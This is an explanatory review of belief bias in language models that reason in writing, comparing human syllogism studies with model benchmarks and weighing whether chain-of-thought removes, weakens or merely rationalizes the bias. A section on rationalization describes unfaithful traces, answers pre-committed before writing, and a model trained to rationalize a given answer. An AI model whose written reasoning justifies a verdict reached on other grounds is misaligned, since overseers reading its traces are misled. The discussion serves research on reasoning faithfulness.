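# Belief bias in language models that reason in writing

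## Validity, believability and how belief bias is scored

Belief bias is the tendency to judge whether an argument is logically valid by whether its conclusion is believable. Psychologists first described it in people, who often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) reported the same tendency in a large language model that answered without first writing out its reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers disagree about how much of the bias remains when they do.

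### Validity and believability

Most experiments on belief bias use syllogisms. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories by "all", "no", "some" or "some … not". It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. The premises don't have to be true in reality. Any conceivable situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false shows that the syllogism is invalid.

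Believability is whether the conclusion agrees with what is known about the world. Many papers on language models call it plausibility. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, treat it as yes or no, and count a conclusion as plausible if it is factually true.

An argument can have either property without the other, which gives four combinations. The valid argument with a believable conclusion in the table below comes from the test set of Dasgupta and colleagues, and the other three rearrange its categories. (Some syllogisms are valid only if every category has at least one member. None of these four depends on that.)

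| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No flowers are animals. All reptiles are animals. Therefore no flowers are reptiles. | No flowers are animals. All reptiles are flowers. Therefore no reptiles are animals. |
| **Invalid** | All reptiles are animals. No flowers are reptiles. Therefore no flowers are animals. | No flowers are animals. No reptiles are flowers. Therefore no reptiles are animals. |

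The valid-but-unbelievable argument has a false premise, that reptiles are flowers. But anyone who accepts that premise, and that no flower is an animal, must also accept that no reptile is an animal.

The flaw in the invalid argument with a believable conclusion is easy to miss because both premises and the conclusion are true. If "dogs" replaces "flowers", the premises are still true, since all reptiles are animals and no dogs are reptiles, but the conclusion that no dogs are animals is false. The premises therefore do not guarantee the conclusion about flowers, which is true for other reasons.

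Someone who judged by believability alone would get two of the four arguments right: the valid one with the believable conclusion and the invalid one with the unbelievable conclusion. Psychologists call these cases congruent because logic and belief give the same verdict. Logic and belief conflict in the other two cases, which are called incongruent, so an experimenter can use only those to tell whether a reasoner is following logic or belief.

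### Belief bias in people

Dasgupta and colleagues compare their model's results with human results from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Psychologists had been reporting belief bias since at least 1928, but much of the older work was open to criticism because some studies ran no significance tests and others used badly worded problems. A rival explanation was that people misread "All A are B" as also meaning "All B are A", and then reason correctly from the misreading. To rule this out, Evans and colleagues used only premises of the forms "No A are B" and "Some A are B", which mean the same when reversed.

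They also chose their categories so that a conclusion would look true with its terms in one order and false with them reversed. For example, "some addictive things are not cigarettes" is easy to believe, but "some cigarettes are not addictive" is hard to believe. A separate group of 32 people rated the conclusions on a seven-point scale, and their ratings confirmed the difference.

The participants were students at Plymouth Polytechnic. In most conditions they read each problem as a short passage in the style of a current affairs article and said whether a given conclusion followed. Their instructions were to take everything in the passage as true. The table shows the percentage of conclusions they accepted.

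| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

A perfect reasoner would accept every valid argument and reject every invalid one. In the first experiment, participants accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not the argument was valid. They paid more attention to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable, accepting 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones. The bias was therefore larger on invalid arguments. The later experiments showed the same pattern, although in the third it fell just short of statistical significance. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. They also suggested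 that people may not fully understand logical necessity, and so feel free to follow their beliefs as long as the premises do not contradict the conclusion.

The third experiment is evidence that the bias was not just due to participants misunderstanding the task. Its instructions stressed twice that "yes" was the right answer if and only if the conclusion followed from the passage, and a large bias remained.

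The second experiment also compared 16 people who thought aloud while solving the problems with 16 who stayed silent, which is relevant to language models that reason in writing. The people who thought aloud accepted 75% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, against 63% in the silent group. Evans and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any type of problem. With so few people, each solving one problem of each type, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, so it is weak evidence that thinking aloud makes no difference. Still, the results give no sign that putting the reasoning into words reduced the bias.

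In the same experiment, people who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mostly mentioned both premises, while those who rejected it tended to bring in information irrelevant to the argument. The recordings did not show whether the reasoning or the decision came first. Evans and colleagues interpreted some of the explanations as rationalizations of a decision already made on the basis of belief, and others as real reasoning from the premises.

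### The first demonstrations in language models

Dasgupta and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They wrote twelve clusters of four new syllogisms, because published ones might have been in the model's training text. The four syllogisms in each cluster used the same three categories and covered every combination of validity and believability, so a difference in the model's answers could not come merely from the words in the problem. They also wrote a version that replaced the categories with nonsense words, about which a model should have no beliefs.

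The researchers showed the model the argument and measured the probability it gave to two fixed continuations, one calling the argument valid and the other invalid. The verdict was whichever continuation gained more probability compared with a bare prompt. This comparison corrects for any general leaning towards one of the phrases. The verdict is a direct answer in the strictest sense, because the model has no chance to write out any reasoning before it.

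Chinchilla's verdicts depended mostly on whether the conclusion was believable, though validity had a smaller effect. It called around 90% of arguments with believable conclusions valid, whether or not they were, and leaned strongly towards "invalid" when the conclusion was false. The researchers noted that people also accept believable conclusions about 90% of the time. That figure matches the first and smallest of the 1983 experiments. In the two later ones, people accepted only about two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so the model was arguably more biased than most of the students.

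Telling the model to evaluate the arguments carefully made little difference. Putting two solved examples with nonsense words before the question reduced the bias, but much of it remained.

The form of the question mattered more. When Dasgupta and colleagues gave Chinchilla only the premises and asked it to choose the valid conclusion from all the possible ones, it was right 70 to 80% of the time (chance was 8%), and believability made little difference. So the model had some ability to solve syllogisms. The strong bias appeared when it had to judge whether a complete argument was valid, which is how most later studies test for belief bias.

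The journal version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), compared models directly with people instead of using old human data. The researchers recruited 625 people online in the United Kingdom and gave each of them one of the syllogisms shown to the models. They tested five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 trained further to follow instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The people and all five models were more accurate when valid syllogisms had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Training to follow instructions had no consistent effect on the bias.

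The people, the larger PaLM 2, its instruction-following version and GPT-3.5 were all more sensitive to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable, as in 1983. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 did not clearly show this pattern. Even among arguments with the same validity and believability, the models tended to get wrong the ones that people got wrong more often.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias. Models may copy mistakes that people make in the training text. Or they may rely on belief because most text describes believable things, so favoring believable statements usually helps them predict text. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

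### Answering with and without written reasoning

The main results of 2022 and 2024 all come from fixed answers scored in this way, so they describe models that give a verdict without writing anything first. There are now two common ways to get models to reason in writing before they answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason step by step in writing before it answers. The prompt sometimes includes worked examples, but the method does not change the model itself. The model's written reasoning becomes part of the text it uses to produce its verdict.

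A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, without being asked to. Its developers trained it to do this, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer. Among the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, the Qwen-3 models are reasoning models, while the Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 models are standard models without that training.

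Lampinen and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting in a supplementary experiment. In some cases it led large models to rely more on logic, especially when the prompt included examples of the exact kind of reasoning the problem required. The study did not include later reasoning models.

### The content effect and the congruent-minus-incongruent score

To compare models, or the same model with and without written reasoning, researchers need the bias as a single number. Bertolazzi and colleagues introduced one that they call the content effect, or CE. Let A stand for a model's accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, on one of the four combinations. Then

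CE = ½ × [ (A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable)) + (A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable)) ]

CE is the average of how much a believable conclusion helps the model recognise a valid argument and how much an unbelievable conclusion helps it reject an invalid one.

Suppose a hypothetical model correctly judges 95% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 65% of those with unbelievable conclusions, a difference of 30 points. It also correctly judges 95% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 70% of those with believable conclusions, a difference of 25 points. The average of the two differences is 27.5 points, so CE is 0.275.

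A CE of 1 means that believability decides every verdict, and a CE of 0 means that it gives no advantage on average. Negative values, down to −1, would mean a bias in the opposite direction. CE needs to be read alongside overall accuracy because it does not measure how well a model reasons. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score about 0.

The formula also works for the students of 1983 if accepting an invalid argument counts as an error. In the first experiment they were right on 92% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 46% of those with unbelievable ones. On invalid arguments they were right 8% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 92% when it was unbelievable. The differences are 46 and 84 points, so CE is 0.65. The same calculation gives about 0.39 for the second experiment and 0.50 for the third. These numbers are at best a rough comparison for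 language models, because the studies of models use other arguments and other instructions. Because CE is an average, it also doesn't show that the bias in the first experiment was nearly twice as large on invalid arguments as on valid ones.

The other common measure is the congruent-minus-incongruent score, which is accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on arguments where they conflict. Evans and colleagues made this comparison and found 92% accuracy on congruent arguments and 27% on incongruent ones in their first experiment. The invented model scores 95% and 67.5% respectively, a difference of 27.5 points, which equals its CE. The two measures are always equal when a test contains equal numbers of all four combinations. They can differ when the numbers are unequal, because CE gives each combination the same weight however many arguments it contains.

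## Three views of what written reasoning does to belief bias

Researchers have explained the effect of written reasoning on belief bias in three ways. On the near-removal view, a model that writes out its reasoning can judge whether an argument is valid without drawing on what it knows about the world, so the bias almost disappears. On the remainder view, writing weakens the bias but can't remove it, because the same network produces every written step. On the rationalization view, the believability of the conclusion has often inclined the model toward a verdict before it starts writing, and the model uses the written reasoning only to justify that verdict. The division is a little artificial, since few researchers defend one view against the other two and several papers support more than one.

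### Near removal

One view is that written reasoning nearly removes belief bias, because a mechanical procedure can solve any syllogism. The reasoner restates the premises, replaces the categories with letters, looks for a counterexample and decides whether the argument is valid. For example, the argument "No flowers are animals. All reptiles are flowers. Therefore no reptiles are animals" is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion. With A for reptiles, B for flowers and C for animals, it becomes "No B are C. All A are B. Therefore no A are C." Every A is a B and no B is a C, so there is no counterexample and the argument is valid. The reasoner never uses the fact that real reptiles are animals, because the letters carry no information about reptiles.

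The procedure also catches invalid arguments with believable conclusions. "All reptiles are animals. No flowers are reptiles. Therefore no flowers are animals" becomes "All A are B. No C are A. Therefore no C are B." In a world with only two things, one that is A and B but not C and another that is C and B but not A, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

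A model that answers directly has to do all of this internally before its first word. A model that writes out its reasoning can do one step at a time and build on the steps already written. If it follows the procedure, believability doesn't affect any step.

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, give a more general theory of why writing might help. They distinguish two kinds of inference. In "geometric" inference, past learning has already put familiar things in order, so the reasoner can answer in a single step. For example, most people know at once that windmills are larger than toasters. In "algebraic" inference, the reasoner works step by step through relations stated in the problem, which takes longer but also works for unfamiliar things. Russin and colleagues propose that content effects arise when the two compete. They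 predict that prior knowledge will dominate direct answers, and that the stated relations will determine the answer only after enough reasoning.

They tested this on transitive inference, in which a reasoner concludes that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C. They trained small networks that could write intermediate steps, made one ordering very frequent in the training data, and then gave the networks problems that stated the reverse ordering. Without intermediate steps, the networks mostly followed the ordering from training, and their answers about items that were not neighbors matched the stated relations less often than chance. With more steps, the answers shifted towards the stated relations, and items further apart in the ordering needed more steps.

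This is good evidence that writing can overcome a strong prior. However, the right answer in these tasks always followed from the stated relations, as it does in a valid but unbelievable syllogism. Syllogism tasks also include invalid arguments. To reject one, a model has to establish that the conclusion does not follow, and working along a chain of relations doesn't do that by itself.

Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *BIS Reasoning 1.0*. They built a Japanese benchmark of 5,000 valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, and attribute success on it mainly to "explicit reasoning optimization" rather than to a model's size or its specialization in Japanese. They also found that one model did much better when it was set to reason more before answering. But they conclude that belief bias "remains a fundamental limitation across architectures and training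 paradigms".

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) go further in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, writing that the best of the 14 models they tested "appear to function more like formal logic engines" than like people with human biases. More accurate models tended to be less biased, but they leave open whether better logic reduces bias or less bias allows better logic. Their claim is about the models, not the effect of writing. The study provides little evidence about what a written trace contributes because every prompt asked for a one-word answer, including the one that told the model to think step by step.

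### A remainder

The remainder view starts from the fact that replacing "reptiles" with A does not delete the word "reptiles" from the text the model is processing. The same network chooses the letters, restates the premises and decides whether a counterexample exists, and its knowledge of the world can interfere at each step. To reject the argument about flowers above, for example, a model has to consider the possibility of a flower that is an animal. If its training makes that possibility unlikely to come up, it may stop searching too early and call the argument valid. With a valid-but-unbelievable argument, the model may instead reject the claim that all reptiles are flowers.

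A small risk at each step can add up. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of going wrong because of believability, and that the model never notices the mistake. A trace of 10 steps would then go wrong about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and a trace of 30 steps about 26% of the time. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how the bias could nearly vanish on short syllogisms and return on longer arguments. Someone who thinks written reasoning nearly removes the bias would answer that a long trace also gives the model room to check its work, so mistakes need not accumulate.

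Bertolazzi and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting greatly reduced the bias in models' verdicts, and in one case they describe it as almost eliminated, which supports near removal. But they also found that validity and plausibility overlap in the models' internal representations, and that this overlap was about as strong when the models wrote out their reasoning. This supports the remainder view, since the source of the bias seems to still be there. They do not know why the verdicts improved even though the overlap did not shrink. They examined the representations only just before the verdict, and suggest that later work follow them through the whole reasoning trace.

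Bertolazzi and colleagues also conjecture that the overlap comes from the training text. In most texts that contain logical arguments, the valid ones also have true premises, so a model sees few valid arguments with false premises and may learn to treat validity and truth as nearly the same thing. Lampinen and colleagues likewise suggested that the bias might come from the training text. If the conjecture is right, the association affects whatever the model writes, including its reasoning, and removing it would probably take different training data. Bertolazzi and colleagues have not tested this.

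Other work on the internals of models supports the same view. Poddar and colleagues cite Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) as finding that belief biases contaminate the mechanism that models use for syllogisms. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes similar contamination from belief-encoding components outside the inference circuit, and gives it as a reason for adding formal verification to a language model. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) presents a similar system, in which a small model translates each syllogism into logical formulas and a theorem prover (a program that checks what follows from them) determines whether the syllogism is valid. Both systems are entries in a competition that rewards accuracy and penalizes belief bias. They take the final judgment away from the network, although believability could still distort the translation.

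### Rationalization

The views that written reasoning nearly removes belief bias and that it leaves some behind both assume that the trace helps determine the verdict. A model's training does not guarantee this. If the model leans towards "valid" as soon as it has read a believable conclusion, that lean can influence every word that follows, and a fluent argument for "valid" is easy to produce. The trace would then be a rationalization, as Evans and colleagues suspected of some of their students' explanations.

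In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) report that belief bias on syllogisms persists when models write out their reasoning. They infer that the written steps "may inherit the same semantic shortcuts" as direct answers. In the failures they describe, the model writes reasoning that looks logical but justifies the believable verdict, a pattern they say appears consistently when logic and belief conflict. In their account, models can represent logical form well enough, but knowledge of the world interferes before they reach a verdict.

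Their prompt told the models to ignore plausibility, but also to be concise and conclude within a few sentences. Someone who holds the near-removal view could reasonably say that a few sentences left too little room for the procedure to work. A model that writes a long trace might give a different result with the same prompt.

The rationalization view also draws on research into unfaithful traces, which do not reflect what produced the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer the model has settled on before it starts to write. The study reports that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, can identify the final answer before the trace begins.

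*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that its developers deliberately trained to rationalize a known answer. They put the correct answer in the prompt and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. The training target was the same written reasoning they used for an ordinary comparison model, so both models learned to write the same text, though only the first saw the answer in advance. This gives reason to doubt that anyone could distinguish derivation from rationalization just by reading a trace.

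However, an early verdict is not enough to establish belief bias, because a capable model might recognize a valid syllogism immediately and then write out a correct but unnecessary proof. The rationalization view also depends on the claim that the early verdict follows believability when believability and logic conflict.

Rationalization is also hard to detect by comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning. Researchers often take matching answers as a sign that the reasoning is post hoc, but *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the answers matched mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief about the answer, while unfaithful traces were more likely where its belief was weak.

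### What each view predicts

The table shows what each view implies if it is true of a given model. Most of these predictions follow from the arguments above, and the researchers have stated only some of them.

| | Near removal | Remainder | Rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors on valid-but-unbelievable arguments** | Rare, and no more common than on valid arguments with believable conclusions | Fewer than in direct answers, but still more common than on valid arguments with believable conclusions, especially when the argument is hard | Mostly the same errors as in direct answers |
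| **Effect of more reasoning effort** | The bias falls to about zero once the trace is long enough for the whole procedure | The bias falls, then levels off above zero | The trace gets longer, but the verdict rarely changes |
| **The trace when the verdict is wrong** | A logical slip, such as a misread premise, that has nothing to do with the facts | Mostly sound steps, with a fact about the world brought in at one of them | A fluent defense of the believable verdict, with a step that does not follow |
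| **Inside the model** | The verdict forms as the model writes, and any overlap between validity and truth no longer affects it | The overlap persists during writing and still influences the verdict | The verdict is detectable before the trace begins, and agrees with believability |

A low average bias is not enough to tell which of these views is right. One model might reason perfectly on 90% of arguments and rationalize the believable verdict on the other 10%. In another, believability might have a 10% chance of spoiling the reasoning on any argument where it conflicts with logic. Both models would be right on every argument where logic and belief agree and on about 90% of those where they conflict, so both would have a content effect of about 0.1. Telling them apart requires collecting repeated answers to the same arguments, or examining the traces and the internal activity.

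### Different models, different views

The three views conflict only if they are about the same model on the same kind of argument. A small model that writes a few sentences may rationalize, a larger one may keep some of the bias, and a reasoning model with a long trace may nearly remove it. Even a single model could behave differently at different settings. For example, the networks trained by Russin and colleagues followed their prior when they answered immediately, and moved towards the stated relations as they took more steps.

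In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this kind of variation in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: from the model's internal activity, by interrupting the model and making it answer, and by having another model read the text so far. On general knowledge questions, which mainly require recall, the first two methods identified the answer well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved at more similar rates, which suggests that the reasoning helped the models reach their answers. The contrast was very strong in DeepSeek-R1 and weaker in GPT-OSS. The researchers also compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models derived from it, and could generally detect the answer earlier in the larger models.

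It is unclear which kind of question a syllogism resembles. Deciding whether a conclusion is believable is close to recall, while deciding whether it follows takes reasoning, though a two-premise argument may be so easy for a large model that it also reaches the correct verdict immediately. Boppana and colleagues did not test syllogisms, so their experiments show that both kinds of trace exist but not which kind syllogisms produce.

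The views give different answers to five questions:

1. How much belief bias is left when a model reasons step by step? Near removal predicts almost none, and rationalization predicts that most of it survives.
2. Do the remaining errors come from belief? A model may also fail because the logic is hard, or because it tends to answer "invalid" whatever the argument is about. Such errors would not count against near removal.
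3. Does the improvement come from training a model to reason or from letting it reason when it answers, and does it extend to longer arguments, other languages and newer models? The remainder view predicts that the bias will return as arguments become harder.
4. Does the written reasoning produce the verdict or justify it? This is the main point of disagreement between the rationalization view and the other two.
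5. Does believability still influence the model internally while it reasons? The remainder view says that it does even when most verdicts are correct.

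## How much belief bias remains after step-by-step reasoning

The best evidence on how much belief bias remains after step-by-step reasoning comes from a 2025 experiment in which ten models judged the same syllogisms with and without writing out their reasoning. Two 2024 studies had found that models still made many mistakes on syllogisms with chain-of-thought prompting, but neither could show how much of the bias the reasoning had removed.

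### Chain-of-thought experiments in 2024

In *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (2024), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on NeuBAROCO, a set of 790 syllogisms in English and Japanese. They adapted the problems from a test psychologists had used to study human reasoning. The models had to decide whether the premises entail the conclusion, contradict it or do neither. In 404 of the problems, every statement agreed with common sense. In 238, at least one premise or the conclusion conflicted with common sense, as in "All animals are tomatoes". Another 98 used letters instead of real categories.

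When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had to answer in one word, both did worse on problems with unbelievable content. In English, GPT-4 was right on 76% of the believable problems and 62% of the unbelievable ones, and GPT-3.5 on 56% and 37%. Three solved examples written with letters raised GPT-4's scores to 83% and 67% but did not narrow the gap. In Japanese, the same examples cut GPT-4's gap from 16 points to 7. These gaps differ from the congruent-minus-incongruent score because the researchers sorted problems by content alone. Their unbelievable problems include some whose conclusions do not follow, which disbelief would help a model reject.

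Ozeki and colleagues tested written reasoning on a smaller set of 90 problems. One prompt asked the models to explain their reasoning and then answer. Two others asked them to translate the premises and conclusion first, either into predicate logic or into statements about sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Explanation only | Predicate logic, then explanation | Sets, then explanation |
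|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4, English** | 78 | 83 | 80 |
| **GPT-3.5, English** | 59 | 52 | 54 |
| **GPT-4, Japanese** | 70 | 76 | 74 |
| **GPT-3.5, Japanese** | 58 | 58 | 60 |

Translating helped GPT-4 a little and GPT-3.5 hardly at all. GPT-4's gain of five or six percentage points is only five more correct answers on 90 problems.

The near-removal view relies on a model replacing the categories with symbols and then following the rules. GPT-4 translated 87 of the 90 English problems correctly into predicate logic but gave 15 wrong answers, so at least 12 of them followed a correct translation. Ozeki and colleagues concluded that the main weakness was in the reasoning itself. For example, GPT-4 often answered "contradiction" when the right answer was "neither", a mistake a model can make with any content. Its translations into sets were less reliable. It took "All animals are tomatoes" to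 mean that the two sets are identical, a misreading that Evans and colleagues designed their premises to rule out in people.

Ozeki and colleagues found a belief effect in direct answers and many errors after written reasoning. They did not split the 90-problem scores by believability, so their study does not show whether the reasoning reduced the effect.

Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) split their results by believability in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*. They tested twelve open models from the Pythia and LLaMA families, with 160 million to 70 billion parameters. Each problem gave two premises, the eight possible conclusions and a "nothing follows" option. The first prompt asked the model to think step by step. A second prompt then asked for its final answer, which counted as correct if it included at least one conclusion that followed.

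The researchers filled all 64 possible pairs of premises with ten sets of categories to make 640 believable problems. They also made 270 problems whose correct conclusions were false in the real world. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four LLaMA-3 models after written reasoning.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-3 8B** | 71 | 53 | 1 |
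| **LLaMA-3 8B, instruction-tuned** | 78 | 65 | 30 |
| **LLaMA-3 70B** | 59 | 54 | 10 |
| **LLaMA-3 70B, instruction-tuned** | 54 | 57 | 33 |

Seven of the eight LLaMA models did worse when the correct conclusion was unbelievable, and the exception was the instruction-tuned 70B model. A second analysis pointed the same way. When the correct conclusion was unbelievable, LLaMA-3 8B gave a believable one instead 22% of the time. It made the opposite mistake 12% of the time. (For the same model's relative loss of accuracy on unbelievable problems, the paper prints 10% in one place and 26% in another. The accuracies give 26%.)

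Belief bias remained when these models reasoned in writing, but their reasoning was very short. The researchers allowed 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the base models and 70 for the instruction-tuned ones, and restating two premises uses up a good part of that. They didn't test the same prompt without reasoning, so their results don't show whether reasoning reduced the bias.

Most of the mistakes can be explained without belief. The right answer was "nothing follows" for 37 of the 64 premise pairs, and none of the base models got more than about 10% of those pairs right. The instruction-tuned models did better, but the best reached only 33%. People in earlier psychology studies got about 41% right. LLaMA-3 8B seemed to choose conclusions that looked like the premises, so that a premise with "some" led to a conclusion with "some". This rule of thumb predicted 83% of its errors on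 invalid pairs and 63% on valid ones.

Further training also reduced the bias. After training on syllogisms with nonsense words, LLaMA-3 8B solved 95% of the believable valid problems and 99% of the unbelievable ones without writing any reasoning.

### Ten models with and without written reasoning

In a 2025 paper on validity and plausibility, which the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026, Bertolazzi and colleagues made the comparison that the 2024 studies lacked. They built 1,280 syllogisms from the earlier data, using ten triples of related categories, such as "labradors, dogs, canines", for each of the 64 premise pairs and writing a believable and an unbelievable version of each syllogism. Instead of offering nine options, they attached one conclusion to each pair of premises and asked models whether the argument was valid. Of the 64 pairs, 27 have a valid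 conclusion if every category has at least one member, so about 42% of the arguments are valid.

The researchers set aside 70% of the arguments for other experiments and report accuracy on the rest. The percentages in the paper imply 384 test arguments:

- 75 valid with a believable conclusion
- 87 valid with an unbelievable conclusion
- 120 invalid with a believable conclusion
- 102 invalid with an unbelievable conclusion

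The experiment covered ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: three from the Qwen-2.5 family, four from Qwen-3 and three from Google's Gemma-3. Each model was tested with two prompts, one requiring a reply of only "valid" or "invalid" and the other requiring step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. The table shows the content effect (CE) and accuracy for each prompt, with accuracy averaged over the four combinations of validity and believability.

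| Model | CE, direct | CE, step by step | Accuracy, direct (%) | Accuracy, step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | 75.7 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 | 0.072 | 77.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.095 | 81.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 | 0.003 | 80.6 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 0.014 | 86.0 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.017 | 86.5 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
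| Gemma3-4B | 0.213 | 0.104 | 81.0 | 89.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.129 | −0.006 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | 87.3 | 97.5 |

Qwen2.5-32B's results show how these scores are calculated. When it answered directly, it accepted all of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 60.92% of those with unbelievable ones, a difference of 39.08 points. It rejected 98.04% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 67.50% of those with believable ones, a difference of 30.54 points. The two differences average 34.81 points, so CE is 0.348. When it reasoned step by step, the differences were 5.57 points (98.67 − 93.10) and 13.33 points (100.00 − 86.67). They average 9.45 points, so CE fell to 0.095.

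Every model became more accurate when it reasoned, and the bias fell in nine of the ten. The average CE fell from 0.23 to 0.05, leaving a little under a quarter of the bias. Five models ended at or below 0.021, about what the near-removal view predicts. The other five kept a CE between 0.064 and 0.147, which fits the remainder view better, at least before considering the kinds of errors they made.

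Gemma3-12B had the lowest CE after reasoning, but it still accepted 10% of the invalid arguments. It accepted them equally often whether or not the conclusion was believable, so these errors cancel out in CE.

The drop does not happen with every model and prompt, as the results of Maraia and colleagues show.

### Where the remaining bias lies

CE combines errors on valid and invalid arguments. The next table separates them, showing accuracy on the two combinations where logic and belief conflict.

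| Model | Valid, unbelievable: direct (%) | Valid, unbelievable: step by step (%) | Invalid, believable: direct (%) | Invalid, believable: step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 71.3 | 80.8 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.2 | 93.1 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.9 | 93.1 | 67.5 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.4 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.1 | 95.4 | 80.0 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.9 | 97.7 | 90.8 | 97.5 |
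| Qwen3-32B | 89.7 | 87.4 | 85.8 | 97.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.4 | 85.5 | 68.3 | 82.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83.9 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 90.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.7 | 98.9 | 81.7 | 94.0 |

When answering directly, the models mostly erred by rejecting valid arguments. Qwen2.5-7B accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion but only 25 of the 87 with an unbelievable one. In nine of the ten models, the believability of the conclusion affected acceptance of valid arguments more than acceptance of invalid ones, and in Qwen3-32B the two effects were equal. The students in the 1983 study, by contrast, were more biased on invalid arguments.

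Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on valid but unbelievable arguments in nine of the ten models, and the average across all ten rose from 64% to 92%. Qwen2.5-14B wrongly rejected 59 of the 87 arguments when it answered directly and 6 when it reasoned step by step. This improvement is difficult to explain if the written reasoning only justified a verdict the model had already reached, because most of the 59 errors would then have remained.

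Accuracy on invalid arguments with believable conclusions rose in all ten models, from an average of 80% to 92%. As a result, the two kinds of error became equally common on average, but individual models differ a lot.

Bertolazzi and colleagues describe the bias of Qwen2.5-32B as almost eliminated, which is reasonable for a fall from 0.348 to 0.095. Most of the remaining bias comes from accepting invalid arguments. After reasoning, the model still accepted 16 of the 120 invalid arguments with believable conclusions, or about one in eight, and none of the 102 with unbelievable conclusions. Qwen2.5-14B shows a similar but weaker pattern, wrongly accepting 13 of the 120 and 2 of the 102.

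Qwen3-32B is the only model whose CE did not fall. Its CE was 0.063 before step-by-step reasoning and 0.064 after, but the errors that produced it changed completely.

| Qwen3-32B | Arguments | Errors, direct | Errors, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 75 | 3 | 1 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 87 | 9 | 11 |
| Invalid, believable | 120 | 17 | 3 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 102 | 8 | 1 |

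Reasoning fixed nearly all of the model's errors on invalid arguments but did not help with valid arguments that had unbelievable conclusions, where accuracy went from 89.66% to 87.36%. Of the 16 errors left after reasoning, 11 were on these arguments. CE stayed the same because the advantage of believable conclusions shrank on invalid arguments (from 6 points to under 2) and grew on valid ones (from 6 points to 11).

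The slight fall in accuracy is probably noise, since it amounts to two arguments. Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested three wordings of each prompt, and on average Qwen3-32B got 88.9% of the valid-but-unbelievable arguments right both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so the lack of improvement seems real. The model's disbelief could have carried over into its reasoning (the remainder view), or the model could have rejected arguments early and then written reasoning to justify the rejection. Knowing whether the 11 arguments it rejected after reasoning include the 9 it had rejected before would help distinguish these explanations, but the published totals do not show this.

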